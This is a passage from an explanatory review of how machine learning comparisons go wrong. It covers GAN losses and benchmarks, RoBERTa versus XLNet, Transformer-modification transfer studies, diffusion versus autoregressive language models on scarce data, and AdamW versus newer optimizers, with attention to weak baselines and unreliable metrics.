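If each of a discriminator's eight layers can stretch the difference between two images by a factor of 1.5, the whole network can magnify it by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by that layer's maximum stretch factor, so no layer can magnify the difference, although the limit is only approximate for convolutional layers. Unlike a gradient penalty, it requires no extra gradient computation at each step and has no strength λ to tune.

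For each combination, Kurach and colleagues tried 24 settings from earlier papers and 240 more that a Bayesian optimiser chose in batches of ten. They compared the best 5 percent of the resulting models instead of the single best one. As in the earlier study, they also calculated the expected lowest FID for each tuning budget.

Both methods improved on an uncontrolled discriminator, but spectral normalisation needed less tuning. In one comparison, a researcher had to try at least six settings to get an FID below 100 with the gradient penalty, but only two to get a better score with spectral normalisation. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity using the other images in the batch, made results worse when applied to the discriminator. The fixed training length probably disadvantaged the gradient penalty, because models with the penalty tended to improve when Kurach and colleagues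 trained them for another 100,000 steps. The ranking is therefore mainly useful to people with limited computation.

Spectral normalisation helped with the non-saturating, Wasserstein and least-squares losses, and on both network designs, which reached similar scores. Kurach and colleagues recommend the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation as the default, and adding a gradient penalty if there is enough computation available. Their experiments support the non-saturating loss as a safe default, but Kurach and colleagues overstate the earlier study's findings by saying it found no statistically significant difference between newer GANs and the non-saturating one.

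Kurach and colleagues also found published results hard to compare. Some groups calculated FID from 50,000 training images and others from 10,000 test images, with different numbers of generated images. These differences could change a score by more than 10 percent. Papers often left out details of the network or of how the images were cropped, and the published code did not always match the paper. They described an "embarrassingly large gap" between good and bad implementations of the same model.

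Even switching to a similar score can change which models rank highest. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same image features as FID but doesn't assume they follow a Gaussian distribution. The two scores ranked the face-generating models almost identically overall, with a rank correlation of 0.995, but only two models were in the top five on both.

### Thirty GANs in one codebase

In *StudioGAN*, Kang, Shin and Park (2022) rebuilt 30 GANs in one software library so that they could train and score them all with the same code. They mostly kept each GAN's original network. Many of the rebuilt GANs did much better than the published ones, and a few did much worse.

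| GAN | Data set | Published FID | Rebuilt FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN GP | CIFAR-10 | 40.1 | 36.8 |
| PD-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 17.5 | 29.8 |
| SNGAN (residual network) | CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 14.7 | 4.2 |
| StyleGAN2 | CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| SNGAN | ImageNet | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| SAGAN | ImageNet | 18.3 | 51.8 |

BigGAN, a large network with spectral normalisation, improved by more than 10 points without any change to the method. Kang and colleagues suggest that the gain came from different hyperparameters, implementation details and better handling of batch normalisation. They could not explain why SAGAN did so badly. It differs from SNGAN only in its attention layers and learning rate, and their SNGAN came within a point of the published score for that model.

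The old BigGAN score makes later additions to BigGAN look more useful than they were. For example, BigGAN with LeCam regularisation has a published FID of 8.3 on CIFAR-10, 6.4 points better than BigGAN's published 14.7. But in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, adding LeCam regularisation improved BigGAN's score by only about a point, from 4.2 to 3.2.

Although the methods in this benchmark shared code, not all of them ran with their best settings. The original WGAN scored 107.7 on CIFAR-10, roughly twice the 55.2 that Lucic and colleagues reached after their search. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the GANs that did well than about those that did badly.

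It also shows that the best network depends on the data. On a subset of ImageNet whose classes are hard to tell apart, StyleGAN2 scored 21.9 and BigGAN 24.4. On the full ImageNet, which has many more classes, StyleGAN2 scored 33.4 and BigGAN 20.6. Kang and colleagues think StyleGAN2's generator is too restrictive for such varied pictures.

Several of the mistakes they found concern how researchers prepare images and calculate scores:

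- Resizing affects the training data as well as the scores, because common software leaves jagged edges when it shrinks pictures.
- Some code rounds pixel values down instead of to the nearest whole number when it saves images.
- Many papers don't state whether they calculated FID against the training, validation or test images.
- Papers often omit how batch normalisation worked at test time. For one trained BigGAN on ImageNet, FID ranged from 8.5 to 10.9 depending on this choice alone.

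The last of these is a 2.3-point difference between scores for the same trained network, which is larger than the improvements many papers report.

### The loss behind R3GAN

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues set out to show that GANs don't need the many poorly understood tricks that researchers had added to them over time. Their design, R3GAN, combines a relativistic loss from 2018 with two gradient penalties and a more modern network.

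The classic loss judges real and generated images separately, whereas the relativistic loss judges them in pairs. With D as the discriminator's raw score, before any conversion to a probability, the relativistic loss is

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}[\ln(1+e^{-(D(x)-D(\hat{x}))})]$$

The discriminator minimises the loss and the generator tries to raise it. With the classic loss, the generator can do well by moving all its images just past the single boundary between "real" and "generated", even if they end up nearly identical. The relativistic loss compares each generated image with a particular real one, which in effect puts a boundary near every real image. In 2020, Sun, Fang and Schwing found that the classic loss has exponentially many poor solutions in which the generator leaves out part of the data, and that the relativistic loss has none. But training with it may still fail to reach a good solution.

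Huang and colleagues show this with a tiny example. All the real data are at 0, the generator produces a single point θ, and the discriminator is D(x) = ψx. The solution is θ = ψ = 0. Close to it, training follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{\psi}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\frac{\theta}{2}$$

These equations keep θ² + ψ² constant, so training circles the solution and never gets any closer. The remedy is to penalise the discriminator's slope on real images (R₁), on generated images (R₂) or on both:

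$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla D(\hat{x})\rVert^2\right]$$

These penalties push the discriminator's slope towards 0, whereas WGAN-GP's pushes it towards 1. Once the generated images match the real ones, the discriminator should be flat so that it stops pushing the generator away from the solution. In the example, either penalty adds −γψ to the second equation, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. With γ = 0.2, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 10 percent per unit of time.

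Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, either penalty is also enough for larger networks if training starts close to the solution. In practice, training starts far from the solution, and a penalty on real images then does little to control the discriminator's slope around generated images, where it can grow without limit.

They tested this on Stacked MNIST, in which each picture contains three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel. The digits can form 1,000 combinations, or modes, and a classifier can count how many a generator produces. The table also gives the KL divergence between the generated mix of combinations and an even mix (lower is better).

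| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalties on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Training diverged | 693 modes, KL 0.927 |
| Relativistic | Training diverged | 1,000 modes, KL 0.078 |

The second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic loss recovered the 307 missing modes. Changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilise training with the relativistic loss and only the first penalty. These are large differences, but Huang and colleagues give no error bars, saying that their experiments take days or weeks. Their later Stacked MNIST model took only seven hours to train, so a few repeat runs on that data set would probably have been practical. They also don't report a run with only the penalty on generated images.

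Whether a GAN needs both penalties may depend on the network and the data. StyleGAN2 uses only the penalty on real images and trains well on faces. It remained stable on faces even after Huang and colleagues removed most of its other features.

### From StyleGAN2 to R3GAN

Huang and colleagues reached their final design in steps, starting from StyleGAN2. They tested each version on FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs 256 pixels wide, after the discriminator had processed 5 million real images.

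| Version | Generator parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 24.8 million | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 18.9 million | 12.46 |
| With the relativistic loss and both penalties | 18.9 million | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual network | 23.4 million | 9.95 |
| With grouped convolutions | 23.2 million | 7.51 |
| With wider grouped convolutions | 23.1 million | 7.05 |

The features they removed include the mapping network, which turns the random input into a description of an image's style, and a device that shows the discriminator how much the images in a batch vary. Removing all the features worsened the score by 4.9 points. The new loss then improved it by 0.8, and the new network by a further 4.6. The network therefore accounts for 85 percent of the improvement from 12.46 to 7.05. A little of the network's share may come from size, since the final generator has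 22 percent more parameters than the stripped one.

Grouped convolutions produced the largest single gain. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with c channels in and out has 9c² weights, because every output channel uses every input channel. If each output channel uses only a group of 16 inputs, the layer has 144c weights. At the final network's greatest width of 1,536 channels, an ordinary layer would have 21.2 million weights, nearly as many as the whole generator, while a grouped layer has about 220,000. This reduction lets the designers make the network wider.

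The StyleGAN2 paper had concluded that a residual network harmed the generator. Huang and colleagues found the opposite with a differently built one. They point out that the earlier version rescaled the output of each block, which interferes with the direct path that carries information through a residual network unchanged. The earlier result applied to one implementation, but a later group could easily have taken it to apply to residual networks in general.

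Huang and colleagues argue that the loss matters more than its 0.8 points suggest, because its stability left them free to change the network. They also suspect that the stripped StyleGAN2 network was too weak to benefit much from a better loss. On Stacked MNIST, a small residual network without normalisation layers diverged with StyleGAN2's type of loss, which supports their argument about stability. They don't report training the final R3GAN network with StyleGAN2's loss on faces, which would be the most direct test. If that run diverged, their argument would be much stronger, but if it trained well, the network would account for nearly all of the improvement in FID.

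After full training on 200 million images, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on FFHQ-256, compared with a published 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Huang and colleagues tuned the training hyperparameters only for this final model, which gives R3GAN an advantage in this comparison. The versions in the table mostly used StyleGAN2's settings, with a lower learning rate, so that comparison favours StyleGAN2. R3GAN's FID was 6 percent lower than StyleGAN2's in the short runs and 27 percent lower after tuning and full training, but nobody has separated the effect of tuning from that of longer training.

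R3GAN's training recipe is also more complicated than its network. Early in training, it gradually changes the learning rate, the penalty strength, an optimizer setting, the averaging of the generator's weights and the amount of data augmentation. A well-tuned StyleGAN2 might benefit from some of these changes. But the FFHQ-256 model took about three weeks to train on eight graphics cards, so fully tuning both designs would have taken a lot of compute.

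On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report a score of 1.96 for R3GAN and list BigGAN at 14.73, its original published score. Kang and colleagues had already reached 4.16 with BigGAN on this data set, and Huang and colleagues cite their benchmark for another row of the same table. R3GAN is clearly better either way, but its lead over BigGAN is about 2 points using Kang and colleagues' score, instead of almost 13.

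In addition to its FID results, R3GAN had higher recall (a measure of variety) than StyleGAN2 on FFHQ-256, at 0.49 compared with 0.43. Huang and colleagues present it as a simple baseline for future work and don't claim that it beats every other model. It lacks the style controls that make StyleGAN2 useful for editing pictures, and they have not tested it on large images of many different subjects.

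### A newer loss at a fixed training budget

Researchers still propose new GAN losses. Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, derive one from the Bayes error rate, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve when separating real from generated images. The resulting BOLT-GAN resembles a WGAN whose discriminator output is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

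$$L_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\sigma(D(\hat{x}))] - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\sigma(D(x))]$$

BOLT-GAN and the WGAN GP used the same network, optimizer and gradient penalty, and both were trained for 20 passes through the data. BOLT-GAN had the lower FID on all four data sets, with 44.2 against 60.0 on CIFAR-10 and 28.4 against 102.5 on bedroom pictures. Without the gradient penalty, its FID on CIFAR-10 was above 300. The penalty, which controls the discriminator's slope, therefore mattered far more than the choice between the two losses.

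Equal settings don't guarantee that both methods are equally well tuned. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues varied the penalty strength for each method on CIFAR-10, and the WGAN GP's score stayed between 59.6 and 61.1. But squeezing the output also weakens the loss relative to the penalty, so the same learning rate may not suit both. After 100 passes, the WGAN GP scored 68.5 and BOLT-GAN scored 34.9. Kang and colleagues had reached 36.8 with their version of the WGAN GP, only about 2 points worse than BOLT-GAN.

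A GAN with spectral normalisation and the hinge loss, another common choice, was a stronger baseline. After 100 passes on CIFAR-10 it scored 35.8, 0.9 points from BOLT-GAN. When Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues trained BOLT-GAN with three seeds, its score had a standard deviation of 0.8, so the gap could easily be chance. On faces after 20 passes, however, BOLT-GAN led the hinge version by 9.2 to 19.6, so the new loss may have a real advantage there.

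### Good FID scores for the wrong reasons

As image generators improved, FID became a less reliable way to rank them, partly because some GANs use an ImageNet classifier inside their discriminator. FID also relies on such a classifier, so these GANs can learn to match its features without producing images that people find more realistic. Huang and colleagues therefore list them separately. StyleGAN-XL, one of these GANs, has an FID of 2.19 on FFHQ-256, which is better than R3GAN's.

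A GAN can also have a good FID when its pictures don't match the requested classes. Kang and colleagues generated pictures for particular classes with several GANs and used a classifier to check whether they matched. On the hard subset of ImageNet, ContraGAN had a better FID than BigGAN (21.1 compared with 24.4), but the classifier recognised the requested class in only 2.6 percent of ContraGAN's pictures, compared with 23.7 percent of BigGAN's.

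In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) measured the FID of real photographs by comparing random samples of ImageNet's training images with the full training set of 1.2 million. A sample of 10,000 had an FID of 4.13, 30,000 had 1.37 and 50,000 had 0.85. FID is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size here, so 100,000 real photographs should have an FID of about 0.4. Some recent models trained directly to reduce this kind of distance scored 0.39 with 100,000 generated images. By FID, they are as good as real photographs, so the metric has almost no room left to show further progress.

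Vashist and colleagues propose two separate measures based on the distance between an image and its nearest neighbour in the other collection. With φ for the features of an image, n real images and m generated ones, they are

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \min_i \lVert \phi(\hat{x}_j) - \phi(x_i) \rVert, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_j \lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(\hat{x}_j) \rVert$$

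Lower is better for both. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that creates an image by removing noise in many steps, have similar FIDs on ImageNet, 2.09 and 1.92. Their scores on the new measures are far apart. Fidelity, multiplied by 100, is 76.2 for StyleGAN-XL and 58.0 for DiT-XL/2, and coverage is 62.6 for StyleGAN-XL and 53.9 for DiT-XL/2.

Training a model to lower its FID had mixed effects on these measures. One model's FID fell from 1.97 to 0.39, and its fidelity and coverage improved slightly. Another's fell from 1.65 to 0.39, but its fidelity and coverage got worse. The second model also went from 99 steps per image to one, which may explain some of the decline. The new measures have limits too, because they depend on the choice of image features, and a generator that simply copied real images would get a perfect fidelity score.

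### GAN losses in current image generators

GANs have become rare in comparisons of this kind. Only two of the 32 entries in Vashist and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark are GANs: BigGAN, from 2018, and StyleGAN-XL, from 2022. The main attraction of GANs used to be speed, since they produce an image in one pass through the network. Kang and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per image for StyleGAN-XL and almost 50 seconds for a diffusion model. But several newer non-GAN models also need only one pass, and some of them beat StyleGAN-XL on FID, fidelity and coverage.

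Some other image generators also use discriminators. VQGAN uses one to train an autoencoder that compresses pictures into short codes, and a Transformer then learns to generate the codes. Denoising diffusion GANs use one so that a diffusion model can take much larger steps. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues list an FID of 3.75 for such a model after four passes through the network, compared with 3.21 for an early diffusion model that needs 1,000 passes.

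## BERT trained for longer, and Transformer changes that did not transfer

BERT is a Transformer for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. Google researchers published it in 2018, and by mid-2019 several newer models had better scores. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT with a better recipe and found that it matched or beat all of them. XLNet, one of the newer models, regained the lead when its designers adopted much of the same recipe, but this lead was far smaller than its original lead over BERT.

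The LSTM studies used fixed corpora, so every model learned from the same text. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were trained on different amounts of text, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result came from the method or from more data.

### Masked-word training and XLNet's alternative

An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The procedure selects 15 percent of the tokens at random. It replaces 80 percent of those with a placeholder, swaps 10 percent for random tokens and leaves 10 percent unchanged. With M for the selected positions and x̃ for the altered text, the loss is

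$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \ln P(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

In a full sequence of 512 tokens, the model has about 77 tokens to predict. BERT also learned to judge whether two passages had followed each other in the original text. After this pretraining, researchers fine-tune the model by training it briefly on labelled examples of the task they care about.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) objected in *XLNet* that BERT predicts each missing token separately. If "New" and "York" are both missing from "New York is a city", BERT estimates P(New | is a city) and P(York | is a city), so its guess for the second word can't depend on the first. XLNet predicts the tokens one at a time in a random order, so it can learn P(York | New, is a city). It also borrows Transformer-XL's memory of earlier passages.

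### What Liu and colleagues changed

They kept BERT's architecture and masked-word task, and changed most of the rest of the training:

- The program chose new random masks each time it used a text. The original BERT code had prepared ten masked copies of each text, so over 40 passes the model saw each copy four times.
- They dropped the second task and filled each input with consecutive sentences.
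- Batches grew from 256 sequences to about 8,000, and the vocabulary from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens.
- They retuned the peak learning rate, its warm-up period and some of the optimizer's other settings.
- They increased the text from 16 to 160 gigabytes and trained for much longer.

They tested some of these changes on a smaller BERT with 110 million parameters. One test was SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about passages, including some unanswerable questions, with answers scored out of 100. The published BERT scored 76.3. Their own version scored 78.3 with the old masking and 78.7 with new masks, and dropping the second task raised the score to between 79.1 and 79.7. Rebuilding BERT with retuned settings gained 2.0 points, more than either change they tested afterwards.

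XLNet scored 81.3 at this size, with the same text and the same number of training sequences. Retraining BERT had closed 3.4 points of a 5.0-point gap. Liu and colleagues' score of 79.7 with an ordinary BERT also casts doubt on part of XLNet's ablation. Yang and colleagues had trained a Transformer-XL on BERT's task, scored 79.6, and concluded that the Transformer-XL design clearly contributed to XLNet's lead.

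The larger batches did little for accuracy. At equal computation, batches of 2,000 sequences lowered perplexity on the masked words from 3.99 to 3.68, but batches of 8,000 lowered it only to 3.77. Liu and colleagues used batches of 8,000 anyway because larger batches are easier to spread over many machines.

### Equal text, then more text

The main comparison used models with about 355 million parameters. In the table, MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 tests whether it can tell if a sentence is positive or negative. The number of sequences is the batch size times the number of training steps.

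| Model | Text | Sequences in training | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 256 million | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 256 million | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 800 million | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 800 million | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| XLNet, more text | 126 GB | 1 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
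| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

The first three rows use the same books and Wikipedia articles, and the difference in gigabytes probably comes from cleaning. On SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa improved on BERT by 7.6 points. The new recipe on the original text accounts for 5.5 of these, the extra text for 0.4 and longer training for 1.7. The shares are similar on MNLI, where the gains were 2.4, 0.3 and 0.9 points.

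The 5.5-point gain reflects more training as well as better settings, because RoBERTa saw about three times as many sequences as BERT even in its "equal data" run. Liu and colleagues did not separate the two effects. The 0.4 points may also understate the value of the extra text. BERT made about 40 passes through its text during training, so 4 billion sequences would have meant more than 600 passes through the same text. The longest run might have gained much less without new text, but nobody trained that version.

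On the original text, RoBERTa was trained on three times as many sequences as XLNet, and it scores higher on MNLI and SST-2 but slightly lower on SQuAD 2.0. Among the runs with more text, the closest match in number of sequences is RoBERTa with 800 million and XLNet with 1 billion. In that comparison, XLNet leads on two tasks and ties on the third. RoBERTa leads on all three only after training on four times as many sequences as XLNet.

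### Whether a baseline can use ten times the data

XLNet's best published scores came from a model trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, so the original BERT was a poor baseline for them and giving it more text was a reasonable correction. RoBERTa's best run refutes the claim that masked-word training had reached its limit, however much text it took. But it isn't a fair baseline for testing whether models learn more from the same text and computation with XLNet's objective, because it processed four times as many sequences as XLNet. Liu and colleagues concluded only that BERT's objective was competitive with the newer ones, and noted that the other methods might also improve with more tuning.

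XLNet improved when Yang and colleagues retrained it for a revised version of their paper, using RoBERTa's hyperparameters, 158 gigabytes of text and about 4 billion sequences. It scored 90.6 on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.8 on MNLI, compared with RoBERTa's 89.4 and 90.2. On the eight development tasks of GLUE, a collection that includes MNLI and SST-2, XLNet led on six and RoBERTa on two. The two groups still used different collections of text, but their training setups matched much more closely than before.

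Yang and colleagues also compared XLNet with the best of three BERT variants on the original training text. This raised the SQuAD 2.0 baseline from 81.8 to 85.5 and cut XLNet's lead from 6.0 points to 2.3. XLNet's advantage on this task therefore seems real, but it is 1 or 2 points, not the 7 between its early best score and the original BERT's.

### Fifty-one Transformer variants in one codebase

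RoBERTa kept the Transformer's design, but many other groups were proposing changes to it, few of which came into wide use. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many of them in one Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their main results cover 51 variants and a baseline with 223 million parameters.

They pretrained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text and measured its loss on held-out text. They then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. Most variants had about as many parameters as the baseline or needed about as much computation. To estimate the effect of chance, they ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for each variant. The baseline's loss at that point had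 a standard deviation of 0.005 across the five runs.

Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and 11 of those beat it by more than 0.01. These are some of the results:

| Variant | Parameters | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 million | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| RMS normalisation | 223 million | 3.68 | 1.821 |
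| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 million | 2.24 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 million | 3.09 | 1.863 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 0.88 | 2.053 |

Some of the successful changes were small. SwiGLU replaces a simple activation function with the product of two transformations of the input, F₁(x) ⊙ swish(F₂(x)), where swish is a smooth function. RMS normalisation is a simpler way of rescaling a layer's activations. Other successful variants had more parameters or ran more slowly. The Switch Transformer has five times the baseline's parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The remaining successes, including some versions of the Synthesizer design, were developed in the same codebase that was used for the comparison. Narang and colleagues suspect that many improvements depend on details of the code in which they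 were first tested.

The fine-tuned scores are less reliable than the losses. A variant that used a different activation function, GeLU, had the same loss as the baseline but scored 75.8 on language understanding, while the baseline scored 71.7. Even a six-layer version with a worse loss scored 73.6. The baseline's score was probably low by chance, but Narang and colleagues give no measure of spread for these tasks.

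### The objection about tuning, and the reply

Narang and colleagues gave almost every variant the same hyperparameters, taken from an earlier model much like the baseline. The main exceptions were two variants that did badly with the standard optimizer, which they trained with Adam instead. The baseline therefore had the better-tuned settings, an advantage that usually goes to the new method.

They tested the objection on one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After the first eighth of training, it had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. Only two of the 25 other configurations they tried did better than the original settings. The best reached 2.265, which closed about 60 percent of the gap, but only after they cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger.

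They reply that a useful change should work without delicate tuning. They add that if tuning were the main problem, at least a few of the variants should have happened to work well with the shared settings. The first point is persuasive for someone who wants to add a change to an existing recipe. The second is weaker, because settings chosen for the baseline could put most variants at a disadvantage at once. Melis and colleagues had tuned each design separately, but doing the same for 51 Transformers would have taken far more computation. The 2021 results are therefore good evidence that few changes help when researchers add them to a working model, but weaker evidence about how well each variant could perform with its own tuning.

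Errors in rebuilding the variants could also explain the result. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

### A repeat with newer changes

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2021 study at Tencent with 19 mostly newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. Their baseline already included SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, which had helped in the 2021 study and had since become standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen.

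Zhao and colleagues again used one recipe for everything, and scored models by average accuracy on 12 tasks. Three runs of the baseline averaged 48.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six modifications beat that average by more than two standard deviations. With 19 comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Two modifications passed: Softpick, which ignores weak attention weights, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its activity. When they increased the model to 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train with any of three random seeds.

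Three baseline runs are very few for a test this strict. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with three seeds, and a test that allows for the small samples gave a p-value of 0.0053. This is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/19, or 0.0026, so even Softpick would fail that test.

But a change that fails a strict test may still be useful. Seven promising modifications completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all of them beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The largest gain came from a combination that had not been significant in the smaller model. There was only one baseline run at this size, so if it scored low by chance, all seven gains would be overstated. Still, the results are about as consistent with several small, real improvements as with a failure to transfer.

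The results also depended on the metric. Replacing the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function raised validation loss by only 2.4 percent, but average accuracy fell by 16 points. Comparing losses alone would have made this model look nearly as good as the baseline.

### Diffusion language models when text is scarce

Masked-word training has since returned in diffusion language models. These generate text by starting with placeholders and filling them in over several rounds. In training, BERT always selects 15 percent of the tokens, whereas a diffusion model masks a random share r, anywhere from 0 to 100 percent:

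$$L = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in M} \ln P(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive ones, the ordinary kind that predict the next token, on many passes over a limited amount of text. With 100 million unique tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 passes. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes and got worse with more. The researchers recommended diffusion for people with plenty of computation but little text.

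Both kinds of model used a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay is a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters θ a little at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla L + \lambda\theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ∇L is the slope of the loss. Prabhudesai and colleagues had taken their settings from earlier work on autoregressive models, and thought this might give those models a slight advantage. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that large autoregressive models on repeated text need a weight decay of about 3.2, roughly 30 times the usual value. Their losses come from different text, and twice as much of it, so they can't be compared directly with the diffusion results.

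The usual weight decay had seemed adequate because most language models train on each text only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay raises the loss in single-pass training at every computing budget tested, but reduces a measure of overfitting by about 70 percent when text is repeated.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then compared the two kinds of model directly on 100 million tokens of web text. The table gives validation losses.

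| Model and weight decay | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues reproduced the diffusion model's lead. With strong weight decay, both kinds of model improved, and the autoregressive models had slightly lower losses. The diffusion model's true loss could still be just as low or lower, because its reported figure is an upper bound. Xu and colleagues call the two kinds comparable and attribute most of the earlier gap to weak regularisation of the autoregressive models.

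The tuning was also unequal, this time in favour of the autoregressive models. For the autoregressive model with 257 million parameters, Xu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The best combination used a learning rate five times as high as before, so weight decay doesn't explain the whole improvement. The diffusion model used the weight decay from that combination and kept its other settings. The autoregressive lead shrank from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models grew, and a separately tuned diffusion model might well beat the autoregressive one. However, the autoregressive models with strong weight decay needed only 16 or 32 passes, while the diffusion runs were allowed at least 500.

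An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes through 3 billion tokens. Average accuracy on six tasks was 46.8 percent for the autoregressive model and 48.1 percent for the diffusion model. Raising the autoregressive model's weight decay to 0.5 increased its accuracy to 50.0 percent, and adding 10 percent dropout in its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, increased it to 51.3 percent. Gao and colleagues did not make the same changes to the diffusion model, so the result shows only that its lead over a weakly regularised baseline was easy to overcome.

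Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried dropout on their autoregressive models without success, but they applied it to the attention weights. Gao and colleagues found that dropout in that position stopped the loss from rising but hardly improved accuracy. A failed attempt to strengthen a baseline may therefore mean only that the researchers tried the wrong version of a technique.

Random masking does seem to help in its own right. Xu and colleagues trained their strongly regularised autoregressive models with an additional loss for predicting the next token when some earlier tokens were masked. With 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the average loss over five seeds from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens of text, the technique helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Part of what made diffusion models look good on scarce text can be added to an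 autoregressive model, though training then takes more computation.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes further gains for the autoregressive baseline from tuning the batch size, regrouping the text into new sequences on each pass, and sharing embeddings between input and output, which the LSTMs of 2016 and 2017 also did.

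## AdamW against newer optimizers for language model pretraining

AdamW was the standard optimizer for training large language models for years. Several papers then reported that AdamW needed 1.4 to 2 times as much text as new optimizers to reach the same loss. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested eleven optimizers and found that much of this speedup came from poorly tuned AdamW baselines. The best new optimizers were still up to 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW on small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

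Three months later, another group reported a steady speedup of about 1.4 times for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It had adjusted the new optimizers' settings to each model's width, so its result suggests that Wen and colleagues' larger runs had put the new optimizers at a disadvantage.

### How AdamW, Muon and SOAP work

After each batch of text, training computes the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter went up slightly. The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the parameters w. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

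$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also corrects both averages early in training, because they start at zero. Dividing by √v evens out the steps, so a parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 and one whose gradient is always 10 both move by about η per step. If a gradient keeps switching between +1 and −1, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

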